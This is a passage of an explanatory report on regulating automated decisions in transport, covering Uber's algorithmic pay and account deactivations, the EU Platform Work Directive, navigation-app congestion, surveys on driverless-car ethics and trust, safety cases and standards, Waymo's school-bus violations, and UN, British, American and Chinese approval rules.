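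The same question applies to drivers' pay. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) draws on several years of fieldwork among on-demand workers and uses the title's term for variable, personalised hourly pay based on detailed data about workers. The TUC (2026), the British federation of trade unions, also argues that two people can get entirely different pay for the same task. The UK records show that drivers' earnings diverged, but they don't show what two drivers would have received for the same trip. Drivers could run the passengers' experiment only if the app offered one trip to several of them at once.

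### Dismissal by software

Courts have looked hardest at account suspensions because a suspended driver loses their whole income. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, without any personal contact according to WageIndicator. When the drivers asked for the information behind the decisions, Uber argued that people had reviewed the decisions. This matters because European data protection law gives people extra rights against decisions that a computer makes alone.

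In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that argument. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court found that the human reviews were "only a symbolic act" and that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers.

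An earlier order required Uber to disclose the factors in the decisions and their general weight, so that the drivers could challenge them. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers. The penalties came to €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by the drivers' union ADCU. These cases were about access to information, so they don't establish whether the drivers had committed fraud.

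In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers by automated means without adequate notice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Uber said it would appeal. Worker Info Exchange has also brought a claim, covering about 241,000 drivers, alleging that Uber sets pay and allocates work by unlawful automated decisions. Uber categorically rejects the allegation, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026).

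The claimants say UK drivers each lose £5,300 a year (TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*). The Oxford audit found that pay fell by £3.14 an hour, so a driver would have to work about 32 hours a week all year to lose that much. That is plausible for a full-time driver, but only if dynamic pricing caused the whole fall in pay.

### A right to a human decision

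The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to give drivers by law the protections that the Amsterdam drivers had to win in court. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The platform must give the driver written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The driver can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Reviewers need the competence, training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

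Pay gets weaker protection, because software may still set it without a human decision. Platforms must, however, disclose the main parameters their systems use and how much each one matters. Every two years they must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and found that about half of the other countries were still debating legislation. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have adopted parts of the directive. In the remaining countries,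 drivers still depend mostly on general data protection law. The directive will not cover the British drivers in the Oxford audit.

### Does the reviewer change anything?

A person who clicks "approve" on every suspension would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to decide. The Amsterdam court recognized such a review as a formality, but it had to examine individual cases to do so. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends giving reviewers enough time, proper training and decisions that the software can explain. Two people working eight hours each would have less than two minutes per case to review 500 suspensions a day. The directive requires "sufficient human resources" but sets no minimum time per case.

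How often reviewers overrule the software doesn't show whether their reviews are effective. If they reverse 1% of account suspensions, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may trust it too much, as supervisors of reliable automation often do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works.

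For suspensions, a platform could run such an experiment fairly simply by mixing in 100 old cases in which it later established that the driver was innocent, and showing half the reviewers the software's verdict. If the reviewers who see the verdict clear 10 of the 100 drivers and those who don't clear 60, the software is making most of the decisions despite the review. The test would also need to include guilty drivers, because otherwise a reviewer who clears everybody would get a perfect score. The court rulings contain no test of this kind, but they show that a company can have human review that makes no real difference, which is a good reason to demand such a test.

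### When good advice makes traffic worse

Navigation apps raise a different problem, because each user may get exactly what they asked for. The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic case in 1920. Two roads lead to the same town. One always takes an hour, while the other is short but narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so an app that looks for the fastest route will send everybody there. Then x is 1 and everybody takes an hour. The average time for any split is

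x × x + (1 − x) × 1

which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take an hour, so the average is 45 minutes. Nobody is worse off than before, but the split is unstable, since any driver on the long road could save about half an hour by switching.

Pigou's example is the worst case for roads whose travel time rises in a straight line with traffic. Real roads often slow abruptly as they fill, which can make the loss larger. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, selfish drivers still need an hour each, while the best split between the two roads would average about 28 minutes.

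An app company would have trouble reducing the average travel time alone. If 40% of drivers used its app and it sent them all along the long road, the average would fall to about 46 minutes, but its users would take an hour while everybody else took 36 minutes, so they would soon change apps. A city could instead charge for the narrow road. At the best split, each driver on that road delays the others by half an hour in total, so a toll worth half an hour of a driver's time would make the two roads equally attractive. Rotation would be fairer than a toll to people with little money. If half the drivers took the long road one day and the other half the next, they would all average 45 minutes.

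Even the best split counts only the people in cars. Suppose the narrow road is a residential street and an app saves 300 drivers a minute each by sending them down it. The formula counts the five hours saved but not the effect on parents who no longer let their children cross alone. The residents never used the app, so they can't show what they want by switching to another one.

This harm is hard to measure on real streets. A traffic counter can show that a side street has become busier, but not how many of the drivers were following an app, and the companies hold the records of the routes they suggested. For a convincing audit, a company would have to stop recommending certain streets on randomly chosen days while the city counted cars on those streets and on the main road.

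## Surveys of what the public wants

Surveys can reach everyone an automated vehicle affects, including people who never ride in one. Researchers can also ask people who live on a side street whether they accept the traffic that other people's navigation apps send there, which they can't opt out of. However, most of the answers concern imagined situations, and they depend a good deal on the exact question.

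### Forty million imaginary crashes

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors to a website dilemmas and asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" For example, suppose the car's brakes fail. It can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

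Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random. The other twelve tested six characteristics, two dilemmas for each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. The software also varied at random who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers isolate the effect of each characteristic, such as age:

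effect of age = P(young group spared) − P(old group spared)

Participants spared the younger group about three times in four, so its probability of being spared was 0.49 higher than the older group's. They also strongly preferred sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status were weaker. None of these preferences reversed when the 492,921 participants who answered questions about themselves were divided by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

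The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive. They think their sample resembles the internet-connected people most likely to use driverless cars early. That group leaves out many of the pedestrians who will share the roads with these cars.

### A good car for other people

People may not buy the kind of car they consider moral. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States, with between 182 and 451 participants each. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval was 23%.

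The researchers then asked people to imagine themselves in the car with a family member and rate how likely they were to buy it, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimises deaths. Most participants also opposed a law requiring everybody to have cars that minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

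Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring self-sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying safer cars. Suppose automated cars would prevent 800 deaths a year and the self-sacrifice rule would prevent another five. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 160 years to make up for the 800 deaths.

This argument depends on private buyers, but today's driverless taxis belong to fleets. In a Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald, only about 19% of Americans said they would own or lease a driverless car. A taxi passenger doesn't choose the software and may never think about it. That removes some of the commercial pressure against cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but leaves the choice to the operator.

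### Room for a cyclist

Hardly any driver ever has to choose whom to kill. The Moral Machine's dilemmas told visitors everyone's age and fate with certainty, but a real car would have much less information. The Uber car in Tempe, for example, never correctly identified the woman it hit as a pedestrian. Forced choices also leave out what is usually the best option, slowing down earlier.

Awad and colleagues reply that somebody must set the rules in advance, however rare the cases. They also point out that cars divide risk between people even when nobody has to be harmed. The second reply is stronger because it applies to ordinary overtaking.

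Suppose a car is passing a cyclist while a lorry comes the other way, and the car has 2.4 metres of free space to divide between its two sides. With a gap of 1.2 metres on one side, the chance of a collision on that side is one in a million, and every extra 30 centimetres halves it. These numbers are invented, but a real car in this position also has to move closer to the lorry to give the cyclist more room.

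| Gap to cyclist | Gap to lorry | Cyclist hit, per million passes | Lorry hit, per million passes | All collisions | Total harm if hitting the cyclist is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 m | 0.9 m | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 5 |

The middle of the gap gives the fewest collisions. If hitting the cyclist counts as w times as bad as hitting the lorry, the best gap in metres is

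1.2 + 0.15 × log₂ w

which is 1.5 metres when w is 4. Moving over protects the cyclist and puts more risk on the passenger and the lorry driver. The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. That would nearly remove both risks, at a cost of perhaps ten seconds to the passenger and everyone behind.

An engineer therefore needs to know what w should be and how long people are willing to wait. The closest result from the Moral Machine is a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. That preference comes from choices between certain deaths, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether w should be 2 or 16. A survey of how long people are willing to wait would be more useful.

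### How safe is safe enough

*Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites a survey in which people expected driverless cars to be four to five times safer than human-driven ones. This is far less than the thousandfold improvement that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guessed the public would want.

The threshold means little until someone specifies what "safer" refers to. Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes is already five to six times lower than its human benchmark, but the company hasn't driven far enough to show even a fourfold improvement in the rate of deaths.

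Waymo's cars have driven tens of millions of miles in Los Angeles, but according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 9% of 1,280 county residents considered driverless cars safe from crashes. This was the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey, though some of the other 91% may have had no firm view. The university's researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted the technology or the way other drivers would react to it. Residents may also not know Waymo's crash figures, or may not believe a company's account of its own cars.

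In the same survey, 21% of women rated driverless rides as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft.

### Trust, comfort and wording

Recent polls seem to disagree about how many people are comfortable with driverless cars. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 7% of Americans would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, find that about 25% would be comfortable riding alone. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, cites a finding by the motoring organisation AAA that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in one. YouGov, a polling company, asked about trust in driverless taxis. The table shows the answers.

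| Poll | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 7% |
| The same poll | The same people | At least somewhat comfortable riding | 23% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 25% |
| Puma, 2025 | US drivers | Would trust riding | 13% |
| YouGov | 1,002 US adults | A great deal or a fair amount of trust in driverless taxis | 22% |

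Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the poll that Bishop describes, asked "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" and offered three degrees of comfort. A newspaper could fairly report the result as 7% or, by adding the 16% who chose "somewhat comfortable", as 23%. The higher figure is close to Batur and Pendyala's, which also includes people who were only somewhat comfortable.

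British people are warier of self-driving cars than Americans. In YouGov's October 2025 poll of 1,000 adults in Britain, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were equal, compared with 78% in its American poll. Britons were also the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that their greatest fear is job losses. Better driving would not reduce that fear and might increase it.

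### Does riding in one change people's minds?

Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Riding may make people more comfortable, or people who are already comfortable may be more likely to ride. About 7% of the sample had ridden. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, the survey would have produced about the same figures if 20% of the people who were already comfortable had tried a ride and 2.6% of the others had. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering free rides to randomly chosen people and later asking everyone the same question, including those not chosen.

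Comparing places doesn't settle whether access to driverless taxis makes people more accepting of them either. TransportXtra's *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars* reports greater acceptance in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have driverless taxis, but gives no figures for those cities. In Los Angeles County, 5% of residents had used a driverless service in the past year, while 28% had used an ordinary ride-hailing service. Nationally, 5% told Pew that they ever ride in a driverless car, although most Americans live where no such service exists. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a local service has evidently not made most people regular users or persuaded them that the cars are safe.

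YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo fell in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Both can be true, since a person may dislike a company and still want to use its service. A small minority of the public can also be enough to fill a taxi fleet, so growth in trips doesn't show that most people approve.

Trips taken in automated vehicles don't measure the views of people outside them. *An acceptance divergence* describes an older European survey in which 63% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable near automated vehicles as pedestrians, compared with 55% as travellers in conventional cars. In Batur and Pendyala's newer American data, the difference is small, with 22% saying they would be comfortable walking or cycling near an automated vehicle and 24.5% driving alongside one.

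### From answers to design

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules for these conflicts in 2017, before most of the polling took place. Awad and colleagues compare some of them with the Moral Machine's results. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life when a car can't protect both, and nearly everybody supports this priority. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, but the Moral Machine's visitors strongly preferred to spare the young. The rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It also forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those not involved, which seems to prohibit a car from swerving into somebody on the pavement to save its passenger.

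Awad and colleagues warn that the commission will have to explain itself when a car kills a child to spare an adult, but they don't claim that it should have followed public opinion. The prohibition does have a practical advantage, because the software doesn't have to estimate anyone's age in the last second before a crash. Cars can still slow down near schools, since taking extra care around children doesn't require valuing anyone's life less.

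*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding such priorities to the conditions under which a car may drive itself. The resulting "value-aligned operational design domain" includes the usual limits on roads, weather and speeds, along with a ranking of values for each context and rules for when the car should hand a decision to someone else. For example, safety might always rank above comfort, while punctuality might rank above saving fuel on the way to an important meeting but not on a leisure trip. Some pairs of values can stay unranked, as in Censi and colleagues' rulebooks.

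AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), the researchers' own summary, suggests that designers look for conflicts before a car goes on the road. For example, two cars that meet where a road narrows may each calculate that the other should give way. In another case, a dog runs out, and the car can swerve towards an oncoming car, hit the roadside barrier or hit the dog. The summary states that the first two options risk only material damage. That seems too optimistic about swerving towards an oncoming car, and it shows that a ranking isn't enough, because the car also needs to estimate how likely each option is to hurt someone.

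The handover rules are also limited, because a passenger can decide whether to arrive late but has no time to decide whether to brake for a dog half a second away. The passenger also shouldn't decide how close to pass a cyclist, because the cyclist bears most of the danger. Rakow and colleagues themselves consider it a challenge to find out reliably what the people affected value.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the view that no method will ever fully align a machine with human values. They write about robots that keep learning after release, and mention self-driving cars only in passing, but their three conditions for accepting the remaining risk fit road traffic well:

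- The risk must be limited. This depends on its likelihood and severity, but also on how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small risks add up.
- Somebody must be able to justify it publicly, which includes explaining who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress.
- The judgement must stay open to revision as new facts appear.

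Waymo's stops in San Francisco's bike lanes are a useful test. Each stop does little harm, but the harm from thousands of them adds up. The passenger benefits, while cyclists bear a risk they never agreed to. The city can revise the arrangement by setting fixed pick-up points, as it has on Market Street. On this reading, the stops meet the third condition more clearly than the first two.

The framework is harder to apply before a car reaches the street. Under the framework, robots would first learn in organisations such as museums or hospitals, where it is clear who has a stake and people can supervise closely. Public roads lack these conditions. A panel of experts and stakeholders would decide which risks are acceptable in each setting, but the framework gives no numerical threshold and does not specify who would oversee the process.

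### What counting answers cannot decide

Some answers vary too much between studies to build into a car's programming. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, few people approved of a car that kills its passenger to save one pedestrian. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people drove a simulated car themselves, and about half were consistently willing to drive off a cliff to save a single person. Choosing to sacrifice oneself differs from approving of a machine that sacrifices its passenger, and nobody dies in a simulator, so neither result clearly shows what people truly prefer.

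Preferences also differ between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists Moral Machine scores on a scale where 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest. For saving more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means that every other country's preference was stronger, not that people there are indifferent. Awad and colleagues found that people in more unequal countries were more willing to spare those of higher status. A car could switch rules at a border, as it already does with speed limits, but if it copied this preference, it would give poor people less protection in the countries where they are already worst off.

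*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that adding them up doesn't show what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) similarly criticises researchers for turning a description of opinions into a test of whether software behaves morally. Both are right that a majority can be wrong. But opinions still matter to a regulator, because people have to live with the rules and surveys can reveal objections that engineers overlooked.

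Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents believe communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who have ridden in driverless cars are just as likely to want this. The difficulty is greatest when a majority gains and a minority bears the risk. Suppose a community of 95 drivers and 5 cyclists votes on whether cars may pass a cyclist at 0.9 metres instead of 1.5. Drivers would save a few seconds, but the cyclists' risk would be four times as high, as in the earlier example. If everyone votes in their own interest, the closer pass wins by 95 to 5.

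A regulator could prevent this by setting a limit that no vote can override, such as a rule that automated cars may not expose any group of road users to more risk than human drivers do. The public could then choose among the policies that meet this limit. Waymo's cars would meet it for cyclists and pedestrians, judging by their reported injury figures.

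## Safety cases and official approval

A limit on the risk to cyclists protects them only if somebody checks that the cars meet it before they go into service. Most of the crash data doesn't exist at that stage, so a developer relies on proofs about a few rules, many simulated miles, benchmark scores and the results of supervised test drives. A safety case combines this evidence into one structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

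The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, lists what a developer should give a regulator: a description of the vehicles and their operation, a safety analysis, test results, and evidence that it manages safety properly. The developer must also explain why all this is enough, because even a large number of passed tests doesn't show why it chose those tests.

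### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a company makes this claim: "Wherever the car is designed to drive, it stops for a school bus with flashing red lights, stays stopped until they go off, and fails in at most one encounter in 10,000." The number is invented, but without one nobody could say whether a single violation refuted the claim. The company might support it like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Result that would refute it |
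|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus and its signals in time | Tests on recorded encounters from every side, including from driveways | The recordings resemble the streets where the car will work | A car passes a bus, and its log shows no flashing lights |
| Staying stopped takes priority over clearing the way | Simulations that set the two goals against each other, repeated for every software release | The simulated predictions match those of the released software | A car stops, then moves off while the lights are flashing |
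| Remote assistants answer questions about buses correctly | Tests with recorded video, mixed unannounced into normal work | The assistant's picture is clear and current | More than one answer in 1,000 is wrong |
| The company finds out when a car fails | Video from school-bus cameras, compared with the cars' logs | Enough buses have cameras | A school district reports a violation the company missed |

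Writing the parts down together reveals problems that readers of separate test reports would miss. If the car asks an assistant in 5% of encounters, assistants are right 99% of the time, and the car drives on after every wrong answer, it fails in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of encounters, or five in 10,000. That is five times the whole allowance, even without counting missed signals. If assistants gave one wrong answer in 1,000, their errors would use up half the allowance.

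To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 30,000 encounters in a row without a failure. It could run them in a simulator, but it would then also have to assume that simulated buses look and behave like real ones.

Monitoring tests the claim again after launch. If the claim is true, 20,000 encounters will produce two failures on average, and six or more less than 2% of the time. The company could therefore commit in advance that, if six failures occur, it will withdraw the claim and keep its cars off the road during school hours. Austin's school district counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars in about 13 weeks. That count would fit the claim only if the cars had met about 190,000 stopped school buses, or about 2,900 every school day, which is hard to believe.

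Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to review a safety case for the trajectory-prediction component of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. One defeater in the model's output was that the same operating logs supported one claim about design and another about operation, so the argument for deployment would fail if the logs didn't cover both thoroughly. The objection is sensible and this way of getting it takes little effort, but the model didn't strictly follow the prescribed format, and a person still has to decide which objections matter.

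The argument also has to cover more than the car. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates arguments about the product, the process that produced it, its compliance with laws and standards, the context, and the soundness of the reasoning itself. In the school-bus example, a reviewer who checked only the product would not notice that the company had forgotten to repeat its simulations after an update. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) adds hazards that arise when a car's software accepts instructions in words. A passenger who is late for work might tell the car to go round the bus, so the safety case needs a sub-claim that the car will refuse.

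### What the standards require

Four standards cover different parts of this work, and a school bus in low sun is enough to tell them apart.

Under ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, the hazard might be a camera's computer crashing as the car approaches the bus. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Hazards that need special measures get a rating from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development and testing. The driver of an ordinary car may see the bus and brake, but a driverless taxi has no driver, so the rating for preventing the harm takes its worst value and the overall rating usually rises. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that the standard encourages developers to trace each safety requirement to the tests that check it.

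ISO 21448 would apply if the camera worked as designed but the sun behind the bus washed out its red lights. Engineers test the conditions like this that they know about and search for ones they haven't thought of. They also consider foreseeable misuse.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to components that use AI. If a network learned to recognise school buses from examples, its developers have to specify what the examples must contain, check that they do, argue that the trained network is safe enough for its role, and monitor how it performs in use. A training set with hardly any buses seen from driveways would count as a defect even if the code were correct.

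UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole product, including maintenance and any people the car depends on. It lists many topics that the case must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving and doesn't prescribe any technology. Phil Koopman was the principal author of its first draft.

Safety arguments now cover more than they used to. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a British-based group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, says that its 2019 guidelines covered only the safety case required by ISO 26262. Its newer structure treats personal transport as a service and runs from development to decommissioning. But neither these standards nor IEEE 2846, which covers assumptions about other road users, specifies how many stopped school buses an automated car may pass.

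### Waymo's case and its critics

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes the method behind the company's safety case. The top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo assesses three categories of hazard: architectural, behavioural and in-service operational. A failed sensor would probably be an architectural hazard, driving round a school bus a behavioural one, and a backlog of requests to remote assistants an in-service operational one.

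In the method described in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), safety emerges from the design during development. Before launch, it is a prediction that the company judges acceptable, and confidence in that prediction should then grow with use. A separate procedure, the Case Credibility Assessment, checks whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy.

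Waymo (2025) also announced that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The trade site EVMagz reports that the auditors found the programme in line with an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, a standard mainly about what a safety case must contain and how it must be structured. They also audited the remote assistance operation. The audit took several months and ended in November 2025, so it probably overlapped with the weeks when faulty software was sending Waymo's cars past school buses in Austin. This is compatible with the audit's findings because the auditors examined how Waymo builds its safety argument, not how its cars drive. A passenger who reads "independently audited" may well assume that the auditors checked the driving.

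In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman complains that Waymo twice promised a fix but the violations continued. He expects that there are many more violations than the known ones, because a school district whose buses have no enforcement cameras wouldn't notice them. This objection concerns the fourth line of the sample case, whether the company finds out when its cars fail. Koopman also values NTSB investigations even when nobody has been hurt, because a company's response to the board's recommendations shows outsiders how seriously it takes safety.

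Waymo can fairly say that its injury record is much better than that of average drivers. But it has published only the method for its safety case, not the complete case with its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which claim depended on stopping for school buses, or whether the violations led the company to change it.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted what ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first worldwide rules for such vehicles. The forum adopted one text for each of two treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without such approvals, among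 them the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which tracks the negotiations, reports that Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. Its drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The draft global regulation states its driving requirements mostly in words. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. The draft sets no numerical limits for either duty.

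The general standard is that of a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on how manufacturers may show that a system meets it. They can compare the system with a reference driver or show that it behaves as such a driver should. The proposal does not favour either approach and leaves each manufacturer to explain its choice. Two companies could therefore use different methods to show that they meet the same standard, and a regulator would have trouble comparing them.

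Most of the remaining duties concern the evidence:

- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, the processes by which it finds, reduces and tracks risks from development until after the cars are on the road. Auditors inside and outside the company check it periodically.
- It must validate the car in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic, and show that its simulators are credible and what their limits are. Authorities can demand further tests.
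- The car must record safety-related data, protect it from tampering and make it retrievable in a standard format.
- After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

Monitoring needs measures that give a warning before people get hurt. The European Commission presented one attempt in October 2026, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American collection of recorded driving. Their best measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. For time to collision, the figure was 83.2%. Neither measure would detect a car passing a stopped school bus on an empty road, so authorities also need counts of broken rules.

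Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated that it would take effect in about a month. The official notice, United Nations (2026), is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation did not need this waiting period, but it binds nobody directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and can give written reasons if it finds that it can't do so.

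Governments are already identifying gaps in the rules. A British paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. Japan has proposed examining cars driven by a single end-to-end AI model, because investigators may be unable to trace the cause of a crash within such a model. Another British paper raises possible requirements for what a car should do when expected remote support doesn't come, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Draft amendments are due by January 2029.

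The definition of a road user is also unsettled. The advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts noted that the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects if animals were included. The experts put off the decision.

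### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard as the UN, a "careful and competent" human driver. The law commissions whose work led to the Act had consulted on three options, listed in the Scottish Law Commission's report: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

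Whether a car is compared with the average driver or a careful one can decide whether it is approved. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have two injury crashes per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 22. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4. A car with three crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Waymo's comparisons with average drivers therefore wouldn't be enough to show that its cars meet the British standard.

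Under the Act, a company must obtain authorisation for the vehicle and answer for how it drives. Operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board need a licence. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, which is a stronger safeguard against secrecy than an audit. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements and much of the detail to come later in secondary legislation. *In use monitoring of AVs*, by the British transport research company TRL, proposes that each manufacturer's safety case should specify the monitoring needed to check its own arguments. The last column of the sample table specifies this monitoring.

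In the United States no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that it meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards and order a recall. The same process applies to Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which NHTSA examined in September 2026. The federal standards cover features such as brakes and crash protection. Sidley noted in March that there was no federal regulation of automated driving itself, so a car could meet every standard and still fail to stop for school buses.

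American law also makes it awkward to require a safety case, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would clarify the agency's powers and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

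China approves vehicles before sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved the first two Level 3 cars, from Changan and Arcfox, for particular stretches of road. Driverless taxis run under permits from individual cities. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more detailed provisions. Chinese officials may therefore be able to measure more than regulators who use only the UN text. A carmaker that prepares for one regime would still have done much of the work needed for the other.

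### Traffic lights under the EU's AI Act

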